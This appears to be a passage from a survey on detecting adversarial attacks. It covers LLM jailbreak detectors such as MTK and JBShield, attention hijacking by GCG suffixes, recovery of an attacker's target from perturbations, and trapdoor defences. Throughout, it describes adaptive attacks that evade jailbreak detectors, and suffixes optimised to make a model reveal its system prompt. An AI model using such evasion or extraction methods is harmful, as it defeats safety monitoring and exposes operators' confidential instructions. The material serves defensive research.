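Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is the detector that missed most SAA prompts in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. It doesn't look for a fixed direction or value in the activations. It follows which known prompts a new prompt most resembles as the model processes it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes three stages:

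1. The defender collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts and records each one's activations at its last token, in every layer. None of the references is a jailbreak.
2. For a new prompt, the detector sorts the 1,600 references at each layer from most to least similar. It finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the list. The result is one number per layer, which is low when the prompt's closest neighbours are harmless.
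3. An isolation forest scores this series of numbers. It is an anomaly detector that splits data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate an item from the rest. Unusual items separate quickly. The defender trains it on harmless prompts only and chooses a threshold for the desired false positive rate.

The invented example below uses only the single nearest harmless reference.

| New prompt | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
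|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain harmful request | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Jailbreak | 15 | 60 | 3 |

In the early layers, the jailbreak's activations are close to those of the harmful reference prompts, because it contains a harmful request. By the late layers, they have moved close to those of the harmless prompts, which would explain why the model answers it. A detector that read only the late layer might fail to flag the jailbreak, but the full series of activations across layers looks different from an ordinary question's.

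The researchers tested MTK on ten kinds of attack, including optimised ones such as GCG and AutoDAN, jailbreaks collected from the internet, and requests translated into Zulu. Its average AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models. As with other detectors, its detection rate fell sharply when fewer false positives were allowed. MTK caught 93% of GCG prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

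### Adaptive tests of MTK and four earlier detectors

The same researchers ran adaptive attacks on MTK and four older detectors. Each attack was a version of GCG with the second aim of making the prompt look harmless to that detector.

HiddenDetect measures how far activations point in a direction associated with refusal. HSF applies a small neural network to the last layer. SaP checks whether activations lie inside a region it has learned to classify as safe. GradSafe compares gradients, as the section on output scores explains. The researchers set each threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

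| Detector | TPR, Llama-2 | TPR, Vicuna | Jailbroken and undetected, Llama-2 | Jailbroken and undetected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The older detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks, while MTK caught 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. This is good evidence that attacks can avoid the traces the older detectors rely on. The evidence that MTK's trace is hard to avoid is weaker, because MTK's designers also designed the attacks on it.

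Those attacks also faced a technical obstacle, because GCG needs a gradient and a position in a sorted list doesn't have a useful one. The researchers therefore had the attacks optimise substitutes for MTK's score that were based on how far a prompt's activations lie from the references. An attack that optimises a substitute may fail to find suitable prompts even if they exist. Carlini and colleagues' warning about attacks that lack a usable gradient applies here too.

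The last two columns of the table are estimates. The researchers multiplied the success rate by the share of attacks that the detector missed, which assumes that the two are independent. They did not count the prompts that both worked and passed the detector. On Llama-2, 72% of the attacks on MTK succeeded and 24% passed the detector, so the true share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

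On Vicuna, 88% of the attack prompts succeeded and 15% passed MTK undetected. If both figures describe the same set of prompts, at least about 3% must have done both, since the figures add up to 103%. In that case, successful attacks do not necessarily leave a trace that MTK can detect, although the attacks by MTK's designers seldom evaded it.

The researchers tested three versions of the attack on Llama-2 in more detail, with average detection rates of 77%, 96% and 83%. In one setting the rate fell to 29%, but only 21% of those attacks drew a harmful answer. The highest estimate for attacks that both worked and escaped detection was 19%, slightly above the 17% in the table. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activations close to those of harmless prompts in every layer and still obtain a harmful answer.

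Other groups have tested MTK on attacks that were not aimed at it, as Tehabsim and colleagues did in their SAA tests. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) combines MTK's decisions with a separate monitor, but it replays stored prompts, which can't adapt to either.

How well a detector works can depend heavily on the type of prompt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

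*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Swapping a few words got 93% of direct harmful requests past its detector, and a gradient-based attack got all of them past. Neither attack hid any request wrapped in a role-play template, because such templates spread signs of the attack over many tokens. In the layer-skipping test, however, repetition helped persona prompts keep working. Repeating instructions may therefore make an attack more robust but also make its traces harder to hide.

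### False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words

A detector that reads activations may respond to a dangerous subject instead of an attack. It might flag someone who asks how to make a bomb-shaped cake, or a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to prevent them. MTK tested eight detectors on harmless prompts of this kind from a benchmark called OR-Bench, after setting each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

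They then gave the other seven detectors some OR-Bench prompts as extra training examples and repeated the test. The table includes two detectors that don't read activations. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt, and SmoothLLM checks whether small changes to the prompt alter the reply.

| Detector | GCG attacks caught | OR-Bench prompts flagged | GCG attacks caught after extra training | OR-Bench prompts flagged after extra training |
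|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| MTK | 95% | 2% | – | – |

MTK has the best combination of results. But 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts also came from OR-Bench, so the test measured false alarms on a familiar type of prompt. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because every detector in them had seen OR-Bench prompts. MTK still does well there, since the two detectors with equally few false alarms caught fewer attacks. This advantage may not hold for other harmless prompts, since MTK often flagged real users' prompts in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues.

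Thresholds for other activation detectors transfer just as poorly. The probe that blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts used a threshold that flagged 1% of general instructions, but at that threshold it flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark. The detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* flagged 55.7% of difficult harmless prompts at its default threshold. A stricter threshold reduced this to 1% and still caught 99% of jailbreaks, but a defender would need suitable harmless examples to find it.

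### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield flags a prompt only if the model's activations show two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* tested it on Llama-3-8B against five versions of an adaptive attack, whose success rates averaged 46.2%. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples still left success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

The attack did not remove every trace. JBShield found the harmful-content signal in at most 1.1% of the adaptive prompts, but it found the jailbreak signal in all of them. The prompts passed because JBShield required both signals. A detector that used only the jailbreak signal would have caught them, although the attacker could then have targeted that signal instead.

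The paper's proposed replacement measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 readings. It flags a prompt if its readings are unlike those of both ordinary and plainly harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield, and at 1% it caught 81% of them.

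Its detection rate varied across other attacks, each tested with 50 prompts. It caught all the SAA prompts, all the Base64-encoded requests, 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. PAIR's rewritten requests read like natural prose, and their activations are close to those of harmless prompts. A strange-looking suffix apparently disturbs the refusal direction more recognisably than a fluent attack does.

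The SAA result differs sharply from MTK's on Llama-3. The two studies may have prepared their SAA prompts differently, but the difference suggests that a detector can miss a trace in a model's activations because of how it summarises them. The replacement's designers ran its adaptive test themselves, which is also a weakness of MTK's test, and they used only one model.

### How a suffix takes over the model's attention

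Detectors show that certain activation patterns accompany attacks, but a researcher has to interfere with the model to find out whether the attacks depend on those patterns. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did this for GCG suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, mainly on the small chat model Gemma2-2B.

A chat system adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's reply should begin. These template tokens come after the suffix, and the model computes the first word of its reply from the last of them. Information can move from one token's position to another only through attention. The suffix can therefore influence the reply through the template tokens, or directly once the reply has started.

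Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked these routes one at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens nearly always made the attack fail, while blocking the direct route to the opening of the reply only occasionally did.

They then ran the opposite test on 300 pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair contained the same harmful request, but only one had a suffix that worked. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the failed attack succeeded in most cases.

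Blocking the main route might stop an attack only because the model no longer says "Sure". To test this, the researchers started the reply with an agreeable phrase themselves and blocked the route again. For most suffixes, blocking it still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The suffixes were evidently doing more than producing the phrase for which GCG had optimised them, so a trace of how a suffix works is not the same as a trace of its objective.

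To measure a suffix's influence, the researchers calculated its share of the attention output at the last template token. If v_S is the suffix's contribution and v is the total from all tokens, its dominance is

D = (v_S · v) / ‖v‖².

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0) and the remaining tokens contribute (0, 1). The total is (3, 1), which has a squared length of 10. The suffix's dominance is 9/10 and the remaining tokens' is 1/10, so the suffix largely determines the total.

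In the later layers of Gemma2-2B, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful GCG attacks, the harmful request itself contributed almost nothing.

Across 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that those with higher average dominance at one layer tended to succeed on a larger share of harmful requests (correlation 0.55). The relationship persisted when they looked only at prompts the model had refused, so it wasn't simply a result of the model's decision to comply.

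Finally, they weakened the strongest 1% of the contributions from a user's message to the template tokens. They did this for every prompt, without first checking whether it was an attack.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a high AUROC because it shows the attacks depended on the pattern the researchers had measured.

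High dominance is therefore an effect trace that comes from how GCG suffixes work, at least on these models. Jailbreaks in general don't require it, since handwritten prompts can work with much less. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not search for optimised suffixes that succeed with low dominance, or measure how many ordinary prompts a dominance-based detector would flag.

The mechanism may also explain why some activation detectors miss attacks. MTK, HiddenDetect and JBShield all read activations at the end of the prompt, where a dominant suffix leaves little sign of the harmful request. MTK could detect SAA-style prompts on Llama-3 once Tehabsim and colleagues had removed the suffix, which would fit this explanation. Nobody has yet measured dominance in those prompts, but if it is high, the suffix's dominance hides signs of the harmful request while being a trace of the attack itself.

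Dominance measures only the size of the suffix's influence. Two suffixes could have the same dominance but push the model towards different replies, so a defender could not infer the attacker's target from dominance alone.

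## Recovering the attacker's target from the input

A defender who has found an optimised input may also want to know what the attacker was trying to achieve. If an attacker set out to make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as "cat", and succeeded, the target is the model's output. But the defender can't tell from the label alone whether the attacker chose it, because an untargeted attack only pushes the image away from its correct class and accepts any wrong label. The defender also can't tell from the label which program altered the picture, or which model the attacker used to do so. A person can usually see what the picture contains, but an automated service needs another way to recover the original class.

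### What the wrong label reveals

In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) tried to predict an attacked image's original class using only the wrong label the model gave it. They ran an attack on a set of images and recorded which original classes tended to lead to each wrong label. For each new attacked image, they guessed the most probable original class given its wrong label. With an untargeted version of FGSM on MNIST digits, the guess was right 40% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

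The test was repeated on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, where a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. The table gives results for the network ResNet-50.

| Attack | How it selects the wrong class | Original class recovered |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random target | At random | 0.3% |
| FGSM, least likely target | The class the model considers least likely | 6.0% |
| FGSM, untargeted | Any wrong class | 16.3% |
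| DeepFool | The class with the nearest boundary | 18.7% |

Untargeted attacks reveal more because they usually move the input into a neighbouring class. With DeepFool, the wrong label was the model's second-ranked class for the original picture 66% of the time. When Li and colleagues kept running untargeted FGSM until another network, AlexNet, was at least 90% confident in the wrong class, the recovery rate fell from 15.8% to 8.3%.

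An attacker who picks the target at random removes this trace, because the label is then unrelated to the original class. The defender then has to examine the image to learn more.

### Estimating the perturbation

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the problem in general terms. The defender has the attacked image x′ = x + δ but not the original x, and wants to estimate the perturbation δ using the model or a substitute. From that estimate, the defender hopes to infer the original class and the part of the image through which the attack worked.

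The sum alone doesn't determine its parts, because a pixel with a value of 103 could be an original 100 plus 3 or an original 105 minus 2. The defender therefore needs some knowledge of what photographs normally look like. Gong and colleagues obtained it by training a denoiser D, a network that estimates the original image from the attacked image x′. The difference x′ − D(x′) is an estimate of the perturbation.

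They trained the denoiser on pairs of original and attacked ImageNet photographs, using three attacks on five networks. Its training penalised two kinds of error:

- differences between the pixels of the denoised image and those of the original
- differences in how a classifier responded, both to the denoised image compared with the original and to the estimated perturbation compared with the real one

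The table compares this method with a denoiser trained only on pixels and with Denoised Smoothing, an earlier defence that also tries to preserve the classifier's answer for the original image.

| Method | Pixel error | Original answer recovered | Wrong answer reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 9.3 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.2 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

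The pixels-only denoiser produced the images closest to the originals but recovered the classifier's original answer less than half the time. A perturbation works because of its pattern, so a small part left in the image can still fool the classifier even when the average pixel is almost right.

For the last column, the researchers added the estimated perturbation to the original image and checked whether the model gave the same wrong answer as before. This tests the estimate well, but a defender couldn't run the test because it requires the original image.

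Gong and colleagues also made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the classifier's answer. In one example, an attack had made the classifier label a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, as a "shower curtain". Maps made from the new method's estimates matched the true ones more closely than those from the other two methods. The maps show where the attacker's changes had the most effect, but not necessarily which pixels were changed, since PGD usually alters nearly all of them.

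The method recovered the original answer 94.6% of the time against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that was not in its training data. An adaptive attack that took the denoiser into account reduced this to 36.3%. The estimated perturbation still reproduced the wrong answer in 57.1% of cases, so the attacker had hidden much, but not all, of the information.

### Identifying the attack algorithm

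Other researchers have used perturbations to identify the program that made them. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish unattacked images from those altered by five attacks (*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, 2021). Nicholson and Emanuele used 17 categories: four attacks at four strengths each, plus an attack that pastes a patch onto the image (*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, 2023). Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues used 13 kinds of alteration (*PRAT*, 2023).

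| Study | From the image alone | With an estimated perturbation | With the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Ambati and colleagues | 73.2% | 80.1% | not reported |

The accuracies in the last column show that attack algorithms leave very distinctive patterns. But a defender must subtract the original picture from the attacked one to compute the true perturbation, and they rarely have the original. They might find it if the attacker started from a published photograph. Otherwise, the middle column is a better guide to the accuracy they could achieve.

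Access to the true perturbation also makes unattacked images trivial to recognise, because their perturbation is zero everywhere. The classifier of Souri and colleagues recognised all of them this way. When it had only the CIFAR-10 images, it recognised just 12% of the unattacked ones and attributed the rest to some attack.

A simple estimate of the perturbation can be enough. Nicholson and Emanuele compressed each attacked image with JPEG and subtracted the result from the attacked image. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of the perturbation. The remainder also contains fine detail from the photograph, which matters more when the perturbation is small. When they added four weaker versions of one attack, accuracy with the JPEG estimates fell from 85% to 72%, while accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97%.

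The figures from Ambati and colleagues should be read with some care, because four of their 13 "attacks" are random noise, speckling, blurring and reduced contrast, which need no gradient and were among the easiest to recognise. The classifier most often confused DeepFool, C&W and a similar attack called NewtonFool, which all make very small changes. It assigned 57.2% of attacks missing from its training data to the right one of three broad families.

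Nicholson and Emanuele also checked whether their classifier had learned to associate each attack with particular wrong labels. PGD and Square, an attack based on random search, produced very similar labels when they had no set target. Both most often moved pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, into the same wrong class. The labels depended mainly on the model under attack, but the pattern in the pixels depended on the algorithm, which makes that pattern an optimiser trace. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test adaptive attacks, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could disguise it.

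### Identifying the model the attacker used

An attacker who can't inspect a company's model may optimise an image against a different model and hope that it also fools the company's. This is called a transfer attack. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the image reveals which model the attacker optimised it against.

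They attacked 135 networks that differed in overall design, filter size, activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) and the share of connections removed. They then trained a small network to infer these properties. The table gives its average accuracy for one overall design. Each remaining property had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Attack | From the image alone | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
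|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| C&W | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

FGSM, PGD and C&W compute the attacked model's gradient directly, so their perturbations depend closely on its internal design. NES only estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Square tries random changes and keeps those that help, and even its true perturbations revealed little about the model. An attack can therefore succeed while leaving little trace of the attacked model that this inference method can detect. The inference was also less accurate on a kind of attack unlike those in its training data.

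Yao and colleagues found that the attacks that transferred most easily were the hardest to trace. Attacks often worked across networks that differed only in how many connections had been removed, and their method often mistook one of those networks for another when identifying an attack's source. Attacks made on networks with one of three common activation functions transferred poorly to networks with the other two, and the method seldom confused them. This makes sense, because a perturbation that works on many models can't depend much on the peculiarities of one.

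### Features of the target class

The wrong label reveals the target only to someone who can run the attacked model. A stronger trace would be in the perturbation itself, where a different model could recognise it. The best evidence for such a trace comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

They define a feature f as any number computed from an image. In a task with two classes, let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

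E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E denotes the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the most damaging change allowed:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero, with the minimum over all changes δ in S.

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3, but an attacker can lower that agreement by 0.5 in any image. The worst case is −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robust. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use it anyway. An attacker can then add the cat version of this texture to a photograph of a dog without a person noticing.

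Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks really do this:

1. They chose a target class for each photograph in a training set.
2. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the altered photographs with their target classes, so the labels looked wrong to a person.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

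With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the normal data reached 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

In a second version, each class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might be labelled "cats". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. But the trained network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class, and the network learned these patterns despite the misleading animals.

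Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interprets the experiment differently, as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still did well on correctly labelled test images. Wrong labels can therefore carry useful information by themselves. This explanation is harder to apply to the random-target experiment. Randomly chosen labels contain no information about the photographs, so the link between image and label had to come from the perturbation.

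### Attacks without target features

Even so, an attack does not need these features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and then tried a type of attack that Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019. The attack has to fool one network without changing the answers of other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the perturbation contained general features of cats, the other networks would presumably respond to them too.

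| Images used for training | Accuracy, random targets | Accuracy, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Attacks made not to transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the target classes from the attacks that did not transfer, although those attacks fooled the original network 98% of the time. They seem to exploit peculiarities of the original network instead of properties of cats or dogs.

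Ordinary attacks sometimes leave few target features too, without being designed to. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the average prediction of four other networks, compared with the typical difference in that prediction between real images of the two classes. When PGD could change each pixel by at most 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks produced less than a tenth of that difference, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. A tighter limit apparently makes target features less common, even though PGD at 3/255 still reduced the network's accuracy to 3.7%.

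Avoiding target features made the attacks fragile. The researchers applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary attacks kept their target label 95% of the time, but attacks designed not to transfer to other models kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% of those images returned to their original class. A defender could look for labels that change under such alterations. However, these attacks were not optimised to survive them, so the experiment can't show that an attacker must choose between fragility and target features.

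The findings of Yao and colleagues suggest another possible trade-off for the attacker. A perturbation that transfers well seems to contain features of its target but hide the model it came from, while one that transfers poorly may reveal the model but lack features of the target. This remains a conjecture because the two studies used different networks and tests.

A defender who sees an attack in progress has more evidence about its target. *AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied attackers who can't see inside a model, so they estimate the gradient by sending it many slightly different versions of an image. The method infers the direction in which the image changes between batches of queries and compares it with the gradient for each possible class. It identified the target more than 75% of the time after fewer than three batches, and attackers who tried to hide the target needed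 over 60% more queries. This trace is in the sequence of queries, so it can appear before any image has fooled the model.

### What a text suffix reveals

In a GCG text attack, the attacker usually states the goal in plain words in the request, so a defender can identify it without analysing the suffix.

Some suffixes work with many requests. If the same suffix accompanies a request for malware and a request for a forged document, it can't contain information about which one the attacker wanted. At most, it could reveal the kind of reply the attacker optimised it to produce.

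*Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) suggests that parts of a suffix can be legible in this limited sense. The attack's objective gives more weight to the words in the target reply that set the reply's format, such as those that introduce numbered steps. The resulting suffixes produced replies with the same layout for different harmful requests. Some of the published suffixes are gibberish except for fragments of document markup or words related to the reply's layout. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a person could predict the format from the suffix. A harmless recipe could also use a format such as numbered steps, so someone who recognised the format would learn little about the attacker's purpose.

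The suffix matters more when nothing else in the message could state the goal in plain words. Wang and Qi also optimised suffixes to make a model repeat its system prompt, which many companies treat as confidential. In this attack, the attacker sends only the suffix. On system prompts not used in the optimisation, the replies shared an average of 92% of their tokens with the system prompt.

In such a case, the defender could run the message on the model, withhold the reply, and check whether it contains the hidden instructions. This resembles reading the target class from an image classifier's output. It works only if the suffix succeeds on the defender's model, so a failed attack, or one made for a different model, might not reveal its goal.

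## Traces planted by the defender

The traces described so far arise without the defender's help, but a defender who trains the model can also plant one in advance. In computer security, a honeypot is a deliberately weak machine that attracts intruders so that its owner can watch them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They trained hidden weaknesses, called trapdoors, into a network, so that an optimiser trying to make the network output a given class would find a trapdoor first. The defender knows how a trapdoor affects the network's activations and can check whether new images produce the same pattern.

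### Building and using a trapdoor

The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone corrupts a model's training data so that a secret pattern makes the model give a chosen answer. Here the defender does this to their own model:

1. The defender chooses a faint pattern Δ for each class. Shan and colleagues used five small squares of random noise, scattered over the image and blended in at about 10% strength. Where the pattern's value is 200, a pixel of 100 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110.
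2. The defender adds the "cat" pattern to pictures of other things, labels them "cat", and trains the network on these and on ordinary pictures. Training minimises ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ)), where F is the network, ℓ the loss, y the correct label and y_t the class that the trapdoor protects. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.
3. The defender records the trapdoor's signature, S = E[g(x + Δ)]. This is the average of the activations g just before the output layer, over many images that contain the pattern.
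4. For a new image, the detector looks up the signature of the class that the network chose. It flags the image if the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the signature exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there are only two activations, the signature for "cat" is (4, 1) and the threshold is 0.9. An image with activations (3, 1) has a similarity of 13 / (√17 × √10) ≈ 0.997, so the detector flags it. A real photograph of a cat might have activations (1, 3) and a similarity of 0.54, so it would pass. The method needs this gap because the network gives both images the same label.

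Each class has its own signature, so a match is also evidence of the attack's target. The label "cat" alone could be an ordinary misclassification, but a match with the "cat" signature suggests that someone searched for an input the model would label "cat". A match would be harder to interpret after an untargeted attack, which might end up at whichever trapdoor was nearest. Shan and colleagues tested only targeted attacks.

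### The formal claim

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor effective if adding it to any image of another class produces the target class with probability at least 1 − μ, for some small μ. Their first theorem concerns an attacked image A(x) whose activations are almost the same as those of the trapdoored image:

cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1.

Under the theorem, such an attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. A second theorem covers attackers whose images differ from the ones the defender used in training. The lower bound then falls to 1 − (μ + ρ), where ρ is an upper bound on the statistical distance between the two sets of images. If a trapdoor works 97% of the time (μ = 0.03) and ρ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

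The theorems therefore show that attacks resembling the trapdoor succeed. Detection depends on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoor, so an attack may succeed without leaving this trace.

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, object that a search won't necessarily move towards a nearby shortcut. They built a model that arguably met the training goals for a trapdoor but didn't lure attacks into it. Their design ties the trace more closely to the attacker's objective. It adds a second number to each class score, measuring how strongly the image carries a hidden watermark assigned to that class. An attacker who raises the total score for "cat" will tend to strengthen the "cat" watermark too.

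On CIFAR-10, this cut DeepFool's success rate to 1.9%, or 3.3% when the attack used the detector's output. But even here an attack need not leave the trace, since it could raise the total through the original classifier's part alone. Zhang and co-authors warn that an attacker who separates the two parts could attack the original classifier directly. They therefore propose disguising the join, but tested only known attacks, none of which targeted it.

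### Detection of static attacks

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on handwritten digits, traffic signs, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and faces from YouTube videos. They used six attacks: FGSM, PGD, C&W, Elastic Net (a variant of C&W), and BPDA and SPSA, which work when exact gradients are unavailable. The table gives results with a trapdoor for every class and a false positive rate of 5%.

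| Dataset | Classes | Lowest detection rate over six attacks | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 94.1% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 95.6% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

At a false positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. In a network without trapdoors, attacked images were no more similar to the signature than ordinary ones were. This comparison shows that the trapdoor training caused the trace, which is hard to establish for traces that arise by themselves.

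Removing the trapdoors did not help an attacker much. When Shan and colleagues trained a copy of a traffic-sign network from its answers alone, the copy inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of attacks prepared on it. When they made the network unlearn its trapdoor, attacks prepared on the cleaned version mostly escaped detection, but at most 4.7% of them worked on the trapdoored network still in use. Even attacks prepared on the network before it had any trapdoor succeeded no more than 3% of the time.

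### Attacks on the trapdoor defence

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the 2017 test of ten detectors, designed two adaptive attacks on the scheme shortly before publication. In one, the attacker knows the signature, and nearly 90% of these attacks on MNIST succeeded without detection. In the other, the attacker must estimate the signature. Shan and colleagues write that both attacks "effectively break the trapdoor defense" in its basic form.

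*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) also reports that the detector's AUROC fell to 0.02 and that, at a false positive rate of 10%, it caught no attacks, with the same limit on pixel changes as before. The work took two and a half hours. Carlini's first attempt had already lowered the AUROC to 0.46. It used a formulation that Shan and colleagues had tried without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

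Keeping the signature secret gave little protection either. Ordinary attacks on a trapdoored network produce activations close to the signature, which is how the defender recognises them. Attackers can therefore estimate the signature from their own attempts and learn what they have to avoid.

Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random 5% of the activations and changing the selection unpredictably. The attacker who knew the signature then succeeded about 40% of the time, down from nearly 90%. Giving each class several trapdoors added little. They described these results as preliminary. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the version with random selection on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 5%, all their targeted attacks succeeded undetected, compared with the 2%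 originally reported. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

These results suggest that the trace appears because training makes the trapdoor the easiest route to the target class, and an ordinary optimiser stops searching once it finds a route that works. They also suggest that the trace can disappear when the attacker adds a penalty for similarity to the signature, because the trapdoor is then no longer an easy solution. The search instead finds one of the network's other weaknesses, which planting the trapdoor does not remove.

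The shortcut must also be among the solutions the attacker considers. *Trap-MID* (2024) uses trapdoors against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data, such as a person's face, from a trained model. The trapdoors of Shan and colleagues were ineffective against these attacks because the attacks favour natural-looking images, so the defender had to make the trapdoors look natural.

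*Post-breach Recovery* (2022) describes another option, a system that trains each version of a model with different hidden data. If someone steals one version, the owner deploys another and checks inputs for signs that an attacker optimised them against the stolen one. The system can often withstand about ten thefts. The trace identifies the model the attacker used but not the target class, and it works only if the attacker doesn't have the current version.

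### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) adapted trapdoors to text to detect universal triggers. These are short phrases, found by search, that push a classifier towards one label whatever text they accompany. DARCY trains the classifier to associate certain words with each label. In one example, adding "queen gambit" to a negative film review makes the classifier label it positive. A second network then checks the classifier's last layer for the trapdoors' effect. In most tests against ordinary triggers, DARCY caught up to 99% of attacks with a false positive rate below 2%.

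One of their experiments shows how much the trace depends on the attacker taking the easiest solution. The attacker knew nothing about the detector but passed over the most promising words at each step of the search. With one trapdoor per label, detection fell to about 50% on film reviews, and to 1.6% on another set of reviews with the language model BERT as the classifier. Five trapdoors per label restored these rates to between 85% and 90%, presumably because they accounted for more of the easy solutions. But when the attacker had access to the detector, detection fell sharply even with more trapdoors.

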